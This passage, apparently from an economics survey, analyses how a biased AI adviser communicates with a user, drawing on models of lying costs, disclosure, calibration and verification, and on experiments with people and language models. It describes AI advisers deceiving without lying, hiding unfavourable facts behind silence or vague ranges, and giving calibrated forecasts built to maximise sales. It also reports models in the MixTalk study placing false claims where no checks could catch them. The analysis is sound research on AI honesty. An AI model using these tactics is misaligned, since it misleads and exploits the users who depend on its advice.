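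In the storage example with a bias of b = 0.2, an informed AI can use only two messages. It says "low" if the firm needs less than 10 terabytes and "high" otherwise, and the firm's expected loss is 0.061. Now suppose that one AI in ten is ignorant and always says "low". The firm allows for this by buying more when it hears "low". An informed AI wants the firm to buy more, so it now says "low" for any need up to about 23 terabytes. The two messages then divide the scale more evenly, and the firm learns enough more from informed AIs that its expected loss falls to 0.054, even though it learns nothing from the ignorant ones.

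If the ignorant AIs instead always say "high", which is the answer the informed AIs are biased towards, the firm discounts "high". The cutoff then falls to about 9.5 terabytes and the firm's expected loss rises to 0.064. Frankfurt's complaint therefore holds when the ignorant AIs give the same answer that the informed ones favour.

The benefit is small, and it disappears if the bias is small or ignorance is too common. It also depends on the firm knowing how often AIs are ignorant and what ignorant AIs say. A firm that took "low" at face value would buy too little on average when the AI was ignorant.

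### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

A user who trusts an adviser enough to follow everything it says might as well let it decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the user's uncertainty. In the storage example, if the AI makes the purchase itself, it buys b too much and the firm loses b². At b = 0.12, this loss is less than half the loss from vague advice. Handing over remains better until b is about 0.29. Beyond that, the firm should decide alone, because the AI's messages have no value.

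An adviser's aversion to lying can reverse this comparison. In Kartik's model, as the lying cost grows, the firm's loss from listening approaches zero for any bias b, while its loss from handing over the decision stays at b². *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* gives another reason to keep the decision when the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with full authority finds out which action is best for itself, but one that has to persuade someone else may look for information equally useful to both.

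The case for handing over the decision also depends on the firm knowing the bias and on the bias being moderate. Suppose the AI either shares the firm's interests completely or is hostile and buys whichever amount between 0 and 100 terabytes is furthest from the true need. If the chance of hostility is more than one in seven, the firm does better to buy 50 terabytes without consulting the AI.

Between these extremes, the firm can let the AI decide within limits. The limits come from the same calculation as the trust region, so at p = 0.9 the firm should let the AI buy any amount from 24 to 76 terabytes.

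Dessein finds that keeping a right to veto the adviser's proposals typically makes the user worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is presumably because an adviser facing a possible veto proposes what the user will accept, as the best advisers in Ballyk's experiment did.

### What a little checking adds

Suppose the user can check some recommendations before acting. In the recommendation game with g = 2, the AI is tempted to say "X" when Y is better. If she catches the lie, she takes Y, and the AI gets 1, just as it would have done by being honest. So the AI has nothing to lose by lying, and occasional checks correct individual mistakes without deterring any. If a lie that she catches also costs the AI a penalty F, and she checks a share v of the recommendations, honesty pays when

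v(1 + F) ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 9, checking one recommendation in ten is enough. But she has to keep checking even though she expects to find nothing wrong.

*Verification Required* introduced MixTalk, a game in which language models face a similar problem. One model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 attributes, half of which can be checked at a cost. The second model makes a limited number of checks and then estimates every attribute. The first model receives a heavy penalty if a check exposes a false claim. Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games for each pairing.

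The prospect of checks shifted some of the lying to attributes that nobody could check. In the games with 12 attributes, three of the five models made larger false claims about these attributes than about the checkable ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the average discrepancy, weighted by importance, was 0.38 on the uncheckable attributes and 0.20 on the checkable ones. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 0.21 and 0.04. Gemini 3 Flash made slightly larger false claims about the checkable attributes, and GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims about either type.

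The researchers also had Grok advise GPT-5 mini with no checks, with limited checks and with every disclosed attribute verified. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate with full verification and least accurate without checks, when Grok's false claims increased sharply. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for others.

Among receivers, skill in using checks mattered more than skill in judging claims. These are the results for the games with 12 attributes.

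| Receiver | Accuracy of its estimates | Cost of its checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

All five models were about equally accurate, and nearly all the difference in their payoffs came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini spent so much that it would have done better to check nothing and guess, if its guesses were right even slightly more often than chance. GPT-5 mini spent the least but rejected too many claims. About two-fifths of the claims it rejected, weighted by importance, were true.

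Grok's results improved modestly when it allocated its checks better. The researchers gave it a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute, and a limit on its total spending. In the games with 24 attributes, its checking costs fell by 19 per cent and its payoff rose by 6 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. With 12 attributes, its payoff rose by less than 1 per cent.

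## Does a cost on false statements prevent misleading advice?

In the recommendation game and the storage example, a cost of lying works well partly because the AI has to name an option or a number. If the AI may also answer "somewhere between 20 and 44 terabytes", or say nothing, it can avoid false statements without revealing what it knows. How well the cost still protects the user depends on how she interprets vague answers and silence.

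### Lies without deception, and deception without lies

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying and deception separately. A message is a lie if the true state is not among the states its words describe. Whether a message is a lie therefore depends only on the common meaning of its words and on what the sender knows, not on who hears it.

Deception depends on the listener. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with a belief closer to the truth. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's belief after message m. In state ω, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which she would give ω some chance, such that

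μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that rules out ω. In words, m dilutes the belief that n would have produced with something false.

In the storage example with a bias of b = 0.12 and a lying cost of k = 1, some lies deceive nobody. When the firm needs 50 terabytes, the AI says "62", and the firm subtracts 12 and buys the right amount. Sobel mentions the word "puffery" for inflated claims that the listener fully discounts.

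An AI can deceive without lying. Suppose that it never says anything false but may give a range, and that the firm is credulous and treats every value in the range as equally likely. The firm needs 20 terabytes, and the AI would like it to buy 32. The AI truthfully says, "You need between 20 and 44 terabytes," and the firm buys 32, the midpoint. The firm would also have believed the AI if it had said "20". The AI can get its ideal purchase in the same way for any need up to 76 terabytes, so even a very high lying cost doesn't protect this firm.

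A user who fully understands the AI's strategy can still be deceived. In the recommendation game at g = 2, the AI says "X" in two-thirds of the cases where Y is better. When the user hears "X", she is 60 per cent confident that X is better, which is right on average, but in those cases the message "Y" would have led her to the truth. The false "X" is also *damaging* in Sobel's sense, because another message would have led her to a better action. Yet she does better in this equilibrium than under babbling, where she ignores the AI and so cannot be deceived, which shows that the absence of deception is not enough to make advice useful.

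### When the words are an imperfect measure

Bertomeu and Cheynel's model attaches one cost to making false statements and another to creating false beliefs. The two can conflict because the language in the model describes the state only imperfectly.

Suppose an operator judges the storage AI's number against a standard sizing formula. The formula gives ω + x, where ω is the firm's need and x is an error, perhaps because the formula counts duplicate files. The AI knows both ω and x but can report only one number, m. The firm then buys a(m), its best estimate of ω. The AI's payoff is

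a(m) − (c/2)(m − ω − x)² − (e/2)(a(m) − ω)².

The first term means that the AI always gains from a larger purchase. The second is a lying cost, with weight c, for departing from the formula. The third is a deception cost, with weight e, for leaving the firm with a wrong estimate. (In the full model, the AI has only a noisy estimate of ω.) An AI that cared only about literal truth would repeat the formula's error, because correcting it to help the firm would count as lying by the formula's standard.

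Bertomeu and Cheynel study equilibria in which ω and x follow normal distributions and the report and the purchase are linear. Let β be the amount by which the firm raises its purchase for each extra unit the AI claims. The AI chooses m so that

β = c(m − ω − x) + eβ(a(m) − ω).

The left side is its gain from claiming a little more, and the right side is the added cost. The firm's estimate is right on average, so the last term averages zero and the average exaggeration is β/c. Their equations give the following results when ω and x vary equally, with exaggeration measured in standard deviations of the firm's need.

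| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Share of the formula's error that the AI passes on | Average exaggeration | Share of the firm's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 93% | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 28% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 0.01% |

Raising the lying cost c from 1 to 4 while the deception cost e stays at 1 removes most of the exaggeration, but it also ties the AI's number more closely to a faulty formula, so the firm learns less. Raising e instead gives the AI a reason to filter out the formula's error. The firm then trusts the number more and responds to it more strongly, so the AI gains more from exaggerating and does it more. With no deception cost, the AI passes on the whole error whatever c is, and raising c only reduces an exaggeration that the firm already subtracts.

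The last row of the table helps to explain why, as the lying cost approaches zero in this model, the AI reveals everything but exaggerates without limit. In that row, the AI has hardly any reason to reproduce the formula's error, but the deception cost still gives it a reason to keep the firm's estimate accurate, so the firm learns nearly everything. The lying cost is also so low that the AI exaggerates by 99 standard deviations. When the lying cost is exactly zero, nothing limits the exaggeration, and the only linear equilibrium is babbling. The AI and the firm could still use the vague intervals of Crawford and Sobel's model, with a bias of 1/e.

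Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally. In the last row, for example, a firm that misjudged the exaggeration by one per cent would misjudge its need by about one standard deviation.

They also ask which penalties would make the sender reveal everything at the lowest cost to the sender. When lying and deception are penalised separately, the best combination is a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost. Adding a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading can, in principle, bring the sender's expected cost close to zero. In some cases this added penalty is a rebate, which they treat as a stand-in for leniency towards false statements that mislead nobody.

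The conclusion in favour of strict penalties for deception and some tolerance for untrue words seems right when the receiver can correctly discount what it is told. It is less convincing for an AI whose answer reaches many kinds of reader, because an inflated number that a careful firm corrects for will mislead a credulous one. The conflict between true words and accurate beliefs can also be milder in conversation than in the model, because the AI can report the formula's figure and add that a third of it is duplicate files.

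### An AI that never lies but may be vague

Now suppose the lying cost is so high that the AI never makes a false statement, though it may stay silent. The AI always wants the firm to buy more, and the firm knows this. The firm can then believe any exact figure the AI gives without checking it.

If the AI never spoke, the firm would buy 50 terabytes. An AI that knew the need was above 50 would therefore speak up. Silence would then mean the need was below 50, so the firm would buy 25 when the AI was silent. An AI that knew the need was between 25 and 50 would then speak up too. The purchase after silence falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and eventually to zero. The firm learns the need in every case, even though nobody requires the AI to speak. Economists call this argument *unravelling*, and it goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure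 about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Kartik extends the argument to vague statements and to lying costs of any size. A vague claim costs the sender nothing if the truth lies within the stated range. Otherwise, in his most natural version, the cost depends on the distance from the truth to the nearest value in the range. The firm treats a range as a claim that the need is exactly its lowest value. "Between 20 and 44" then has the same effect as "20", whereas the same true statement led the credulous firm to buy 32. An AI that knows the need is 20 therefore gains nothing by adding the 44.

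With this sceptical reading, the equilibria with inflated claims survive, because an AI would gain no more from being vague than from telling the truth. What the firm learns therefore approaches everything as the lying cost grows without limit, like the result of unravelling, and approaches nothing as the cost shrinks towards zero, like the result of babbling. Kartik assumes that the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is as high as possible.

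There is also an equilibrium in which every AI stays silent and the firm buys 50 terabytes whatever it hears. But the firm would then have to ignore the statement "You need 90 terabytes" even from an AI that would incur a large cost by saying it falsely. Standard refinements rule out this equilibrium for any positive lying cost.

### When silence is safe for the adviser

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind the unravelling result for a manager who reports to a market: that the manager always has the information and the market knows it, and that disclosure costs nothing. If either fails, the manager can withhold bad news, because silence could have another explanation.

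Suppose one AI in four does not know the firm's need and says nothing. An AI that does know will now stay silent whenever the need is below about 33 terabytes. Half of all silent AIs are then ignorant, with an average need of 50 behind their silence, and half are hiding a need that averages about 17. The firm can't tell them apart, so it buys 33. In general, if a share q of AIs is ignorant, the cutoff is

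√q / (1 + √q).

It is still 24 terabytes when one AI in ten is ignorant, and 9 terabytes when one in a hundred is. So even when few AIs are ignorant, the informed ones can conceal a good deal. Sobel notes that partial disclosure may be the only equilibrium when the receiver isn't sure that the sender is informed. He still counts partial disclosure as deceptive if the sender could have revealed the truth.

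A truthful "I don't know" would solve this problem. If the AI cannot say this falsely, an ignorant AI will say it and the firm will buy 50. Only AIs that know the need then stay silent, and their silence unravels as before. This works only if the lying cost applies to the AI's statements about its own knowledge as well as its statements about storage.

A cost of disclosure gives the AI a different way to hide a low need. If revealing the need costs the AI as much as losing 10 terabytes of sales, it stays silent about any need below 20 terabytes, and the firm buys 10. At a need of exactly 20, the AI does equally well by revealing it, which sells 20 terabytes minus the cost of 10, or by staying silent, which sells 10.

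The firm must also know which way the AI is biased, or it can't tell which end of a range to distrust. Suppose that half of all AIs want the firm to buy 12 terabytes too many and half want it to buy 12 too few, and that the scale is long enough that its ends don't matter. "Between 20 and 44" might come from an AI that wants the firm to buy too many and knows the need is 20, or from one that wants it to buy too few and knows the need is 44. The firm buys 32, which is exactly what either AI wants. The statement is true in both cases, but the firm does no better than if it had let the AI decide.

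An adviser may stay silent even when it has good news. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that when both sides have private information about the sender's quality, reporting good news can make the sender look worse, because mediocre senders with good news are the most eager to report it. A user who always takes silence to mean bad news would then misjudge a modest adviser.

These calculations all apply only to a receiver who notices the silence. A customer who doesn't know that insurance policies can exclude existing illnesses won't conclude anything when an AI doesn't mention an exclusion.

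### Accurate forecasts that serve the adviser

Advice often comes as a probability, and it is hard to say when a probability is a lie. Sobel would want to call it a lie if a weather forecaster with good evidence for a 95 per cent chance of rain announced 5 per cent. But he is not sure the term applies, since one day's weather doesn't prove what the forecaster believed.

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) judges forecasts together rather than one at a time. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. An outsider can test this without seeing the forecaster's algorithm. Guo and Shmaya tested the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, 53.1 per cent had an accepted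 offer in that time.

In this model, the sender bears a cost that depends on the average gap between its forecasts and the true frequencies. One of the paper's examples can be restated with an AI that sells products. One product in four suits the user. She gains 1 by buying a product that suits her, loses 1 by buying one that doesn't, and gets 0 if she buys nothing. The AI knows which products suit her and earns 1 for every sale. Without the cost on inaccurate forecasts, she would never buy, because the AI would recommend every product.

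Now suppose false forecasts are very costly, and 25 out of 100 products suit her. The AI says "50 per cent" for those 25 and for 25 of the others, and "0 per cent" for the remaining 50.

| | Products sold | User's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 25 | 25 |
| "50 per cent" or "0 per cent" | 50 | 0 |

Both forecasts are accurate. At 50 per cent, the user is just willing to buy, so the AI makes twice as many sales as it would by telling her everything. She gains nothing from its knowledge. (If she needed a slight inducement, the AI could leave out one unsuitable product.) Reading the forecast sceptically wouldn't help her, because half of the products given the 50 per cent forecast do suit her.

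This is also the reporting rule the AI would choose if it could commit to one in advance, as in Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion. Guo and Shmaya therefore offer an explanation of how an adviser could commit to a rule that nobody can see. It would lose too much if its forecasts were wrong too often.

A weaker penalty does not help the user either. If the penalty has weight k, saying "50 per cent" about one more unsuitable product adds k/2 to the AI's penalty and gains it a sale when the user follows the forecast. In the AI's best equilibrium, the user therefore follows "50 per cent" with probability k/2 for any k up to 2. The AI sells 25 products per hundred at k = 1 and 50 at k = 2 or above, so it benefits from the stricter penalty, while the user's gain is zero at every k.

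Other equilibria exist, including one in which the AI's forecasts carry no information. Guo and Shmaya argue that this one is unconvincing when false forecasts are very costly. If even small inaccuracies carry a proportionate cost, a rational AI will make only accurate forecasts. A user who realises this can take each forecast at face value, and the AI then chooses the accurate forecasts that suit it best. In all but exceptional games, the AI therefore gets the result it would get through commitment. This argument does not assume that the two sides coordinate on an equilibrium.

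Inflated language returns if the penalty is mild for small errors, for the same reason as in the storage example, where a small lie carried almost no penalty. Under one such measure, with k = 1, the AI says "82 per cent" about products of which only half suit the user, and she buys even though she knows the true share is half.

In the recommendation game at g = 2, the AI can likewise replace its unreliable "X" with the accurate forecast "X is better with probability 60 per cent", but the user still averages only 0.67.

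Kartik's model gives a different result when lying is very costly, because precise claims in it must match the state itself. Guo and Shmaya show that their model reduces to one of this kind if the sender may announce only definite states and the cost depends on how far each announcement is from the truth. If lying were very costly, an AI that had to answer "suits you" or "doesn't suit you" would reveal what it knew. The AI that sells products benefits from being allowed to claim uncertainty it doesn't have.

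Scoring each forecast against what happened would remove much of this advantage. Suppose the penalty is k times the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the product suits the user and 0 if it does not. Saying "50 per cent" about an unsuitable product then incurs a penalty of k/4, while saying "0 per cent" incurs none. If the user buys only on forecasts of at least 50 per cent, the AI will give up selling the unsuitable product once k reaches 4. However, an AI that says "50 per cent" because it doesn't know whether the product is suitable also incurs the k/4 penalty, so it may prefer not to answer.

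### What an honesty rule would have to cover

A rule against false statements is still worth having, because it makes precise claims believable. But it would also have to cover what the AI says about its own knowledge. Saying "I don't know" should be a violation if the AI does know, and saying "50 per cent" should be one if the AI is certain, even if its forecasts are accurate on average. These violations are harder to prove than false statements about storage or insurance, because an inspector has to establish what the AI knew when it answered.

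Omissions need a separate provision, with a test of which facts matter, because an AI cannot tell every user everything. Sobel describes a test that the US Federal Trade Commission uses for consumer protection. A practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and materially affects her, and leaving out information can count. Under this test, an AI would have to disclose any fact it knows that would probably change the user's choice, such as an exclusion in the insurance policy it recommends.

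Such a rule is harder to enforce because someone has to judge how a reasonable user would have understood the answer. US securities law, as Bertomeu and Cheynel describe it, uses both approaches. The regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on whether the misstatement caused a loss.

If the rule covers only false statements, a user can still make it cover omissions by asking direct questions. If she asks "Does this policy exclude my illness?" and it does, an AI that never lies has to reveal the exclusion or avoid the question, and avoiding it would itself warn her. But she can only ask if she knows that such exclusions exist.

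## Do people lie less, and believe more, than self-interest predicts?

The theory of lying costs takes k, the cost of lying, as given, and most of the evidence that k is above zero comes from experiments on people. In these experiments, subjects can earn money by misleading strangers they will never meet. Fewer lie than would profit from it, as with Chung and Harbaugh's consultants, and listeners believe more than cheap-talk equilibria allow. Researchers still disagree about the reason. The reason matters to a receiver because some of the proposed explanations for honesty would no longer apply to an adviser that was cleverer or had more to gain.

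### Lies that hurt the other person more

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deception* (2005), Gneezy paired students anonymously. One student, the sender, knew how options A and B would each divide some money between the two students. A always gave the receiver more, and B always gave the sender more. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would earn the receiver more, so recommending B was a lie. The receiver then had to choose an option without knowing what either was worth, and never learned what the other option would have paid or what the sender earned.

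| | A pays sender / receiver | B pays sender / receiver | Senders who lied | People who took B when they could simply choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, small harm | $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% | 66% |
| Small gain, large harm | $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% | 42% |
| Large gain, large harm | $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% | 90% |

When a lie gained the sender $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 cut the rate of lying by about half. When the gain also rose to $10, about half of the senders lied. The last column shows the choices of other subjects, who could divide the money themselves without sending a message. In every row, more people took the money directly than lied to get it, so something about making a false statement put people off.

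Receivers followed 78 per cent of the messages without knowing which treatment they were in or whether the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. Averaged over the three treatments, about 65 per cent of messages were true, so following them was sensible. The experiment therefore shows little about how people treat an adviser they know to be biased.

Counting false messages can also miss some deception. About one sender in five expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommended, so such a sender would have to tell the truth to mislead. Sutter (2009), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, found that some senders do tell the truth for this reason.

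### A fixed type or a graded cost

Gneezy's figures seem to show people weighing the gain from a lie against the harm it does. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) proposed a simpler reading, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome the lie would bring. Harm to the receiver then matters only because it makes fewer people want that outcome.

The last two columns of the table make this plausible. If 54 per cent of people are willing to lie, whatever the amounts, and preferences over the outcomes are as the last column implies, the three rates of lying should be about 36, 23 and 49 per cent. The actual rates were 36, 17 and 52 per cent. Each treatment had 75 senders, so the largest gap amounts to four or five people.

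Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments. They confirmed that their subjects were averse to lying, and again could not reject the two-type hypothesis. Failing to reject it is weaker than finding evidence for it, since samples of this size would also fail to reject many hypotheses that are only roughly right. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, later varied how much honesty cost people and rejected a model with only two types. Their subjects differed by degrees, and the same person's willingness to tell the truth also varied with the situation. An aversion to lying that varies by degree seems to describe people in general better, though some may well never lie for any sum an experimenter can offer.

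The two accounts differ in what they imply about when a receiver should trust advice. In the recommendation game, suppose first that half of all advisers never lie and the others say "X" whenever it pays. For any commission g above 1, "X" is then correct two times in three, and the user can follow it. Now suppose instead that advisers' costs of lying are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A false "X" that the user follows gains the adviser g − 1, so more advisers lie as the commission rises.

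| Commission g | User's average if half of advisers never lie | User's average if lying costs vary from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

At g = 3, every adviser in the last column would lie if the user always followed "X", so she follows it only some of the time and does no better than she would with advisers who had no scruples. With fixed types she needs to know only how common honest advisers are, but with graded costs she also needs to know what the adviser stands to gain.

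The accounts differ just as much on what a test can show. Suppose an observer sees an adviser turn down a profitable lie at g = 2. If people come in two types, this adviser will also be honest at g = 10. If costs are graded, the observer learns only that this adviser's cost of lying is at least 1, and half of the advisers who pass this test would lie to a trusting user once the commission reached 2.5.

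### Reports about a private die roll

In Gneezy's game, a sender might tell the truth out of concern for the receiver. Other experiments have no receiver. Subjects roll a die or toss a coin in private, and their pay depends on the result they report. The researchers can't tell whether any one subject lied, but they know how often each result should come up, so they can estimate how much the group lied.

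*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid between $1 and $6, honest people would claim $3.50 on average, and people who lied to maximize their pay would always claim $6. People who gave up three-quarters of that $2.50 gain would claim about $4.10 on average.

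Many motives could produce this result, including a wish to do what others do. Abeler and colleagues worked out what each motive predicts and ran new experiments to tell the motives apart. They varied how likely the high-paying results were, what subjects believed about other people's reports, and whether the experimenters could later see the true result. The explanation that best fit the evidence combines a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest helps explain why some people who lie about a die roll claim the second-highest number, since the highest looks more suspicious.

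Only the preference for being honest is a lying cost in the sense of Kartik's model. The wish to look honest depends on what an audience would suspect, and it can lead someone to avoid a true but suspicious claim, as Morris's well-meaning adviser did. Still, these experiments are the clearest evidence that many people have some aversion to lying itself, because there is no listener to protect or outwit. But they involve only small sums, and only the experimenter loses money.

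### Saying too much

Cai and Wang (2006) had people play Crawford and Sobel's game. As the theory predicts, less information got through when the sender's and receiver's interests were further apart. But senders' messages revealed more about the state than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than that equilibrium predicts. Economists call this *overcommunication*.

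Average payoffs were nevertheless very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Senders revealed more information than that equilibrium predicts, so receivers could have earned more than the equilibrium payoff if they had interpreted it perfectly. They seem to have lost much of that benefit by misjudging how far to discount the senders' messages.

Many later experiments have also found overcommunication. It doesn't seem to depend on their artificial format, in which senders usually choose a number from a list. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, found both overcommunication and exaggeration when subjects could write whatever they liked, which is closer to how people give and receive advice.

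A lying cost would explain these results, but so would limited reasoning by people who don't mind lying. In a *level-k* model, each person assumes that the other side thinks one step less than they do. In the storage example, with a bias of 12 terabytes and a true need of 50, a level-0 adviser says "50" and a level-0 firm believes it. A level-1 adviser expects to be believed and says "62". A level-1 firm expects this and subtracts 12, a level-2 adviser expects the subtraction and says "74", and so on. Most people stop after a step or two, so their claims still rise with the true need and carry information that would disappear if everyone reasoned without limit.

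An adviser with a lying cost of k = 1 would also say "62" in equilibrium, just as the level-1 adviser does. We therefore can't tell the explanations apart from a single message, so researchers have looked for other differences.

*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2010) tracked senders' eyes while they decided what to say, and found that they looked up payoffs in a pattern that fits the level-k model. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) repeated that experiment's game in Taiwan, with five possible states, and had the same people play a version with three. It found overcommunication again, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. This favours limited reasoning as the explanation, since there is no obvious reason why having fewer states should make lying less unpleasant.

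In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) studied two senders whose preferences the receiver did not know. As players gained experience, exaggeration grew and communication unravelled. This looks like people learning to reason further, but lying costs also predict some growth in exaggeration when players start out naive. If the bias is 10 terabytes and k is 0.23, an adviser facing a credulous firm exaggerates by about 8 terabytes, and this can rise to about 39 once the firm has learned to discount the advice. So only the collapse of communication counts against a substantial lying cost, and having two rival senders may have contributed to that collapse.

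Both explanations are probably partly right. Limited strategic reasoning can't explain the die-roll studies, because the subject has no opponent to reason about, and conscience doesn't easily explain the effect of simplifying the game. The distinction matters to a receiver because it affects how long the extra honesty will last. An adviser that is honest because of a cost of lying can stay honest even if it thinks many steps ahead. But if an adviser is informative only because it stops reasoning early, a more capable one will be less informative.

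### When subjects could also burn money

de Haan and colleagues let senders burn money as well as talk. In their main sessions, the state was a number from 0 to 10, and the sender chose a message on the same scale and an amount to burn. The sender's bias was 1, 2 or 4, which corresponds to 10, 20 or 40 terabytes in the storage example. Subjects played 45 rounds and could see recent results from their own group.

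Senders inflated their claims, and those in high states tended to send "10". Receivers discounted the messages more when the bias was larger. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between the message and the receiver's action fell from 0.94 at a bias of 1 to 0.82 at 2 and 0.45 at 4. At the smallest bias, senders conveyed significantly more information to receivers than in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. There was weaker evidence of the same result at a bias of 2.

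Senders rarely burned money when the bias was small. At larger biases some did, mostly when the state was above 7.5 and they had no room left to exaggerate. They burned far less than full separation requires, but they exaggerated less than other senders, and receivers discounted their claims less. In high states, they also earned more than senders who burned nothing.

Subjects may not have understood how to signal by burning money, so the researchers ran another treatment in which burning was the only way to communicate for the first 20 rounds. With a bias of 1, the equilibrium amount is twice the state. Senders burned about 1 times the state at first and about 1.1 times by rounds 11 to 20. Receivers could learn from these amounts. As soon as free messages became available, senders largely stopped burning money.

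Of the equilibrium models that de Haan and colleagues compared, Kartik's lying-cost model without burned money fitted best. They estimated k at 0.23 for the smallest bias and about 0.15 for the larger ones. In theory, even these modest lying costs can make communication much more informative. In the storage example, with a bias of 10 terabytes and k = 0.23, the firm would learn the exact need whenever it was no more than about 61 terabytes. Its expected loss would be 0.005, compared with 0.031 under the best cheap talk.

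The researchers suggest that k was lower at larger biases because people find it harder to lie to those whose interests are close to their own. They may be right, but the estimate for the largest bias, 40 terabytes, is hard to interpret. At that bias, messages in Kartik's model convey information only if k is above 0.15, so the estimate is at the edge of what the model allows. The comparison also left out level-k models, so some of the behavior attributed to lying aversion could be due to limited reasoning.

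### When the adviser is an AI with a bias

Receivers in these games knew the sender's payoffs, or at least knew they were playing a game. Users of an AI may know only that it could be biased, and even a clear warning may help them less than it should.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of warning people about a human adviser's conflict of interest. Subjects saw a jar of coins from a distance and estimated its value with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the subject's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When the researchers disclosed that an adviser gained from high estimates, subjects discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers also exaggerated more, perhaps because they expected the discount or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.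 Subjects' estimates were worse with the disclosure than without it.

If guilt was part of the reason, disclosure lowered the cost of lying itself, which Kartik's model treats as fixed. An AI would produce the same effect only if it knew about the warning and changed its behaviour in response.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied AI advisers whose bias was not disclosed. Participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions and making decisions on political questions. Their answers moved towards a biased model's leaning, even when it was opposed to their own party. Knowing more about AI was weakly correlated with being less affected.

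The experiments by Kamijo and colleagues and by Liu and Sinchaisri, described earlier, also gave no sign that people start out suspicious of automated advice. But no participants were told that the AI was biased, so the results don't show how much people would discount advice they knew was biased.

How much a user loses by discounting too little depends on the adviser's aversion to lying. In the storage example with a bias b of 12 terabytes, if the firm believes every number it hears and the AI knows this, the AI exaggerates by b/(1 + k). The firm then buys 6 terabytes too many if k is 1, about 10 too many if k is 0.23, as in the experiment with burned money, and the full 12 if the AI has no lying cost.

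## Do AI models behave as if lying were costly to them?

Language models may not share many people's dislike of lying, so researchers have put models in several of the situations used to study it in people. The models often reveal more than self-interest predicts, but many have also readily made false statements when an instruction called for it.

### Language models in the storage game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the exact state ω and its own bias b, which ranged from 0 to 0.12, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. The prompt had three versions: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important.

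The researchers originally planned to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages in all. Llama broke the required format so often that they left it out of the pooled results.

The models usually replied with just a number, equal to the state ω plus the bias b. With a true need of 50 terabytes and a bias of 12, the typical message would be "0.62". When b was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the exact truth.

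A receiver who knows b can subtract it from the message and recover ω, so these messages reveal nearly everything about ω. In the table, 1 means the messages show which of 20 equal bands contains ω, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it.

| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
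| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

When the bias was positive, the models conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. Like people, they conveyed less when the bias was larger. An earlier simulation by Condorelli and Furlan, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, found the same tendency in agents that learned by trial and error within the game. The language models' habits came from other training.

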